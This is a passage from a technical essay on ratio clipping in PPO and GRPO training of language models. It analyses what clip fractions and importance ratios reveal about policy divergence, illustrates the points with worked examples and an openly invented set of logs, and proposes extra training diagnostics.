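| Zheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | At least 256 updates old | 1.22% | Better at first, then collapsed |
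| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards | – | About 0.1% | Often better |
| Chen and colleagues, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, random rewards | – | – | Improved at first, then collapsed |

With two updates per batch, removing clipping destabilized GRPO but not Dr. GRPO or the human-feedback runs, so the number of updates alone doesn't predict whether training will be stable. The age of the data is a better predictor. In both sets of experiments on data hundreds of updates old, training collapsed when clipping was absent or very loose. But single-update runs, which use fresh data, can also collapse, so old data can't be the only cause.

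Advantage scaling has the most direct evidence, because Zhang and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO in the same setup. But unclipped runs can still collapse without the division by the standard deviation, which Dr. GRPO leaves out. The advantage formula that Qi and colleagues give also omits it, and their unclipped runs collapsed.

Short runs can make removing clipping look safer than it is. Without clipping, Chen and colleagues saw R1-Distill-Llama-8B improve from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply. With clipping, the model also improved, and its gradients did not explode. The Dr. GRPO result comes from only 300 steps, and single-update GRPO collapsed later than that.

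Mismatch between the sampler and the trainer could explain some of the remaining failures, including the single-update collapse that Zhang and colleagues attribute to the lack of a trust region. Their software recomputed the old probabilities, so clipping couldn't respond to any such mismatch. In the earlier VeXact experiment, single-update training of a different model failed with an ordinary sampler but reached a much higher reward with an exactly matched one. Repeating the Countdown run with a matched sampler would show whether it still collapses when only clipping is missing.

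## How much do these statistics show the objective to constrain?

A low clip fraction doesn't show how far the policy has moved. With ε = 0.2 and a clip fraction of 0.1%, the average TV divergence could be anywhere from about 0.0001 to 0.1 or more. The importance ratios are much more informative, because their average distance from 1 measures the divergence directly.

### From ratios to distance

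As noted earlier, the TV divergence at a position is half the average of $|r-1|$ over tokens drawn from the old policy. This holds because the old probabilities cancel:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\left|\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}-1\right| = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \left|\pi_\theta(y)-\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\right|$$

*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization with Sample Reuse* (Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras, 2021) shows that the same relation holds on average over the states the old policy visits. Half the mean of $|r-1|$ over a batch therefore estimates the average TV divergence, and computing it requires only the old and current log-probabilities.

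The relation is exact only if the tokens are fair samples from the old policy, which is true in single-epoch training but not from the second epoch on. It is also approximate if the trainer recomputes the old probabilities, because they differ numerically from the sampler's.

Half of $|r-1|$ for a single sampled token is a poor estimate of the TV divergence, which is the average of that quantity over the old policy's draws. Suppose one token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.003 and all the others shrink proportionally, so the TV divergence is 0.002. In 999 draws out of 1,000, the old policy picks some other token, whose ratio is 0.998, and the estimate is 0.001, half the true value. In the remaining draw, it picks the token whose probability rose, so the ratio is 3 and the estimate is 1, which is 500 times the true value.

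Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, give the variance of $|r-1|$ at a position as

$$\sum_y \frac{(\pi_\theta(y)-\pi_{\text{old}}(y))^2}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} - (2\,\text{TV})^2$$

Dividing by the old probability makes the variance large when the probabilities of unlikely tokens change. In the example, the one-token estimate has a standard deviation of 0.032, which is 16 times the true value, so reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value would take about 25,000 tokens. A batch of rollouts easily contains that many, so the noise is a smaller problem for someone reading the logs than for PPO, which clips each token based on that token alone.

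A single ratio can also miss a change in the policy. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and an update moves all of the third token's probability to the second, the TV divergence is 0.25 and the KL divergence is infinite. But half the time, the old policy samples the first token, whose ratio is 1. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) proved in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that with three or more actions, keeping the sampled action's ratio inside the clip range does not bound the KL divergence.

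### Two batches with misleading clip fractions

If every position in a batch were like the 0.001 example, the ratio would be 3 for 0.1% of the tokens and about 0.998 for the rest. The table compares this batch with one in which half the ratios are 1.15 and half are 0.85.

| | A few large changes | Many small changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens outside 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.1% | 0% |
| Largest ratio | 3 | 1.15 |
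| Average TV divergence | 0.002 | 0.075 |
| Average KL divergence | 0.0009 | 0.011 |

If all the tokens with a ratio of 3 have positive advantages, PPO clips 0.1% of the batch on the left and nothing in the batch on the right, where the policy has moved 37 times as far. Two policies with a TV divergence of 0.002 can choose the same token at 99.8% of positions, so they need to differ at only about 16 positions in a given text of 8,000 tokens. With a divergence of 0.075, they need to differ at about 600.

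Both batches are within the limit that clipping is meant to impose. If every ratio stays within ε of 1, the average TV divergence can't exceed ε/2, which is 0.1 here. A clip fraction of zero guarantees only this bound, and only if the library counts every token whose ratio is outside the range, including those that keep their gradient.

### A large ratio can be a small change

Qi and colleagues compare the token described earlier, whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, with an unlikely token at the same position, whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. With ε = 0.2, the likely token's ratio of about 0.81 stays just above the lower clipping limit of 0.8. The unlikely token's ratio is 100, so PPO would clip it if its advantage were positive, even though the likely token's probability changed about 19 times as much.

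The imbalance arises because a fixed ratio range limits each token's change to the same fraction of its old probability, as *BandPO* (2026) points out. The token at 0.0001 can rise by 0.00002 before PPO clips it, and the token at 0.99 can fall by 0.198.

Qi and colleagues say the rare token's rise in probability has a negligible effect on the divergence. That is fair at one position, but if some rare token's probability rose this much at every position, an 8,000-token response would contain about 80 of these tokens instead of about one.

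The absolute change in a sampled token's probability is easy to log, since it equals the old probability times $|r-1|$. Qi and colleagues used this quantity instead of the ratio to decide which tokens to mask, and their algorithm learned faster than GRPO in all five of their large-scale comparisons. This suggests that the absolute change is better than the ratio for identifying which updates to constrain.

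The change in a single token's probability can greatly understate the divergence when the model has many options. If fifty tokens each have a probability of 0.02, and half rise to 0.023 while the others fall to 0.017, the TV divergence is 0.075, but each token has moved by only 0.003. The mean of $|r-1|$ gives the right answer in this case. The two measures are useful together because the mean of $|r-1|$ shows the size of the overall change, while the change in probability helps find individual tokens that have moved a lot.

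### Why ratios don't stop at the edge

As noted earlier, updates from other tokens can push a clipped token's ratio further outside the range. Wang and colleagues proved that a small enough step along the gradient of the whole objective $L$ does this whenever

$$\langle \nabla L, \nabla r_t \rangle A_t > 0$$

The brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Over a million samples from simulated control tasks, the condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task. With ε = 0.2, some ratios exceeded 4 on almost every task.

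*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (Sun, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) reports an even wider spread when training a simulated four-legged robot. With a clip range of 0.9 to 1.1, the ratios ran from about 0.007 to 4.5, so ε is not a maximum on how far a ratio can move from 1. The ratios spread further with more passes over each batch. Language-model training usually makes fewer passes, so these extremes may not carry over, and the GPT-2 ratios described earlier stayed much closer to 1.

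*EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of what happens beyond the edges of the clip range. The old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, one with an advantage of +1 and the other −1. Once the probabilities reach 0.6 and 0.4, both ratios are at the edges for ε = 0.2, and the clipped objective is flat from there on. It has the same value at 0.6 and 0.4, where the KL divergence is 0.02, as at 0.999 and 0.001, where the divergence is 2.8.

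A flat objective also doesn't pull ratios back toward the range. Yao and colleagues address this weakness by replacing the cutoff with a penalty that grows with the change in probability. PPO's clip fraction doesn't show how far ratios have moved outside the range. Measuring that requires the ratios of the clipped tokens, for example their median and maximum.

### Drift from batch to batch

The clip range resets with every batch, so PPO doesn't clip changes that are small within each batch, even if they add up to a large change over many batches. For example, a token whose probability rises by 2% per batch goes from 0.01 to 0.5 in 198 batches without being clipped.

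By the triangle inequality, the TV divergence between the first and last policies is at most the sum of the divergences between successive ones. With an average divergence of 0.002 per batch, 500 batches could add up to 1, the maximum. If the changes pointed in random directions, they would largely cancel and the total would be closer to $0.002\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.045. Comparing the current model with a fixed earlier one on the same text can distinguish these cases, but ratios from individual batches can't.

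The ratios also leave out the last update of every batch. With four minibatches, the trainer computes the fourth set of ratios after three updates, then makes a fourth update and discards the data. Measuring the full change in the policy takes one more pass over some of the old rollouts after the last update.

### Small changes multiply over a response

Without length averaging, the ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios. If each of 8,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.001, the response has become $1.001^{8000} \approx e^8$, or about 3,000 times, more likely, even though each token's ratio has moved only 1/200 of the way from 1 to the clipping limit of 1.2.

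That example assumes all the tokens move the same way. If their log-ratios are independent, each with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the log-ratio of the first $t$ tokens together has a standard deviation of only $\sigma\sqrt{t}$. In *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured this spread for Qwen3-4B solving math problems with code, with responses of up to 8,000 tokens. It closely followed $\sqrt{t}$ at training steps 50, 100 and 150, which suggests that most of the changes within a response were close to independent.

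They also found that a fixed range of 0.5 to 5 would clip this cumulative ratio for almost 0% of early tokens, rising to as much as 20% of late ones. If the log-ratios were normally distributed, a rate of 20% near the end of an 8,000-token response would require each token's probability to change by only about 1% typically. GRPO's usual range would clip almost none of those tokens.

*EPIC* also measures change over the whole text so far. With eight updates per batch on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, its clip fraction was about 20% to 23%. This isn't comparable with GRPO's clip fraction because *EPIC* uses different limits.

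The KL divergence between the old and new policies over complete responses is the sum of the divergences at each position. In the batch with a few large changes, the average is 0.0009 per token, which adds up to about 7 nats over 8,000 tokens. A typical response from the old policy is then about 1,400 times less likely under the new one, even though the TV divergence at each position is only 0.002.

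Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether limiting this accumulation helps. They started from the algorithm by Qi and colleagues, which limits the divergence at each token separately. They made the limit stricter for early tokens, because a change early in a response affects everything after it, and added a budget for the average divergence up to each point. For their post-trained 1.7-billion-parameter model, the limit was 0.15 per token at the start of a response and the budget was 0.015. The batch with many small changes, at 0.075 per position, would stay within the per-token limit everywhere, but its average divergence would be five times the budget.

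Average scores on three sets of competition problems rose by 1.9 to 5.6 points across four models. The compared methods used the same divergence measure and base limit, so the gain probably comes from how the limits treat position and accumulation. But Mao and colleagues report each method's best checkpoint, which favors methods whose scores fluctuate more.

Even a very small divergence per token doesn't guarantee improvement when responses are long. Qi and colleagues proved several bounds, one of which subtracts a penalty equal to the TV divergence summed over a response, multiplied by four times the largest possible reward. With rewards between −1 and 1, a divergence of 0.002 per token over 8,000 tokens gives a penalty of 64, although the expected reward can't change by more than 2. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise calls the classical bounds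 vacuous for long responses. Its tighter bounds depend on the largest divergence at any token, which it argues token-level methods can't control.

### Is clipping idle, or acting on the tokens that matter?

The clip fraction may be low because the learning rate and the small number of updates already keep the policy close to the old one, leaving little to clip. Clipping has no effect until the ratios have moved, and Queeney and colleagues point out that large early steps can push them far outside the range. Step size therefore limits the policy's movement before clipping can. The human-feedback runs in which removing clipping hardly changed the reward fit this explanation.

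The other explanation is that clipping acts on a few tokens that have an outsized effect. Qi and colleagues prevented a collapse by masking only large falls in probability, which supports this explanation, especially since the collapse happened at a learning rate of around $10^{-6}$.

Both can be true of the same run, since most tokens could barely change while a few change a lot. The clip fraction also doesn't distinguish the dangerous falls in probability described earlier from rises in the probability of unlikely tokens, which may be safe or useful. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) objects that PPO discards gradients from high-entropy tokens whether or not they contain valuable exploration.

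A few more logged quantities would help to tell the explanations apart:

- **Half the mean of $|r-1|$ for each minibatch.** A value far below ε/2 means that the policy has stayed close on average. Queeney and colleagues lower the learning rate when this estimate exceeds ε/2 and raise it when the estimate is much lower. Sun and colleagues do without clipping and stop training on a batch when the mean of $|r-1|$ passes a threshold.
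- **The change in probability of each clipped token, split by edge.** This separates small rises in unlikely tokens from large falls in likely ones.
- **The share of the gradient that clipping removes.** The trainer can compute the gradient of one minibatch with and without clipping and compare them.
- **The cumulative log-ratio of each response.** This reveals small changes that add up.
- **The divergence from a fixed earlier model on fixed text.** This reveals drift between batches.

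### An illustrative set of logs

The numbers below are invented. They describe the fourth of four minibatches in a single-epoch run with ε = 0.2. The minibatch contains a million tokens, in responses of 5,000 tokens each. Every advantage is +1 or −1, and every token whose ratio is outside the clip range is clipped.

| Tokens | Number | Old probability | Current probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
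| Clipped at the upper edge | 700 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| Clipped at the lower edge, unlikely | 240 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| Clipped at the lower edge, likely | 60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Not clipped | 999,000 | Mostly near 1 | Mostly near 1 | Typically within 1% of 1 |

The clip fraction is 0.1%. Half the mean of $|r-1|$ is about 0.004, or 4% of the 0.1 limit, so the policy has stayed close to the old one on average. The clipped tokens contribute 6% of that mean but about 70% of the non-negative KL estimate, because the KL estimate gives large changes more weight. That estimate is 0.00017 per token, or about 0.8 nats over a response, so the small changes still have a small total within this batch.

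The 60 likely tokens are the main concern because they make up 6% of the clipped tokens but account for three-quarters of the total probability that clipped tokens have gained or lost. Each has a negative advantage, and its probability has fallen by 0.6, which makes it a "bad update" by Qi and colleagues' definition. The other 940 have each moved by 0.01 or 0.02, and clipping them may slow learning more than it protects the model.

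Gradient size would not have singled out those 60 tokens. A rough measure of it is each token's ratio times one minus its current probability. If the unclipped tokens average 0.05 on this measure, clipping removes about 2.3% of the total, which is 23 times the clip fraction. Nearly all of that comes from the 940 unlikely tokens. The 60 likely ones contribute only 0.03%, so if they are dangerous, it must be because of what their updates do to the model, not how large the updates are.

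Suppose that an extra pass after the fourth update gives a TV divergence of 0.005 for the whole batch, that other batches are similar, and that after 100 batches the divergence from the starting model on fixed text is 0.15. Changes in the same direction could have added up to 0.5, and changes in random directions to about 0.05. The policy has therefore drifted fairly consistently, and neither the clip fraction nor any ratio within a batch would have shown this.

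The clip fraction is low in this run because the updates are small, but clipping may still be essential for 60 tokens in a million. The logs are not enough to determine whether it is. Testing this would require training three copies of the model from the same checkpoint: one with ordinary clipping, one without clipping, and one that masks only the large falls. If the masked copy stayed as stable as the clipped one while the unclipped copy collapsed, those few tokens would be the ones that needed clipping.
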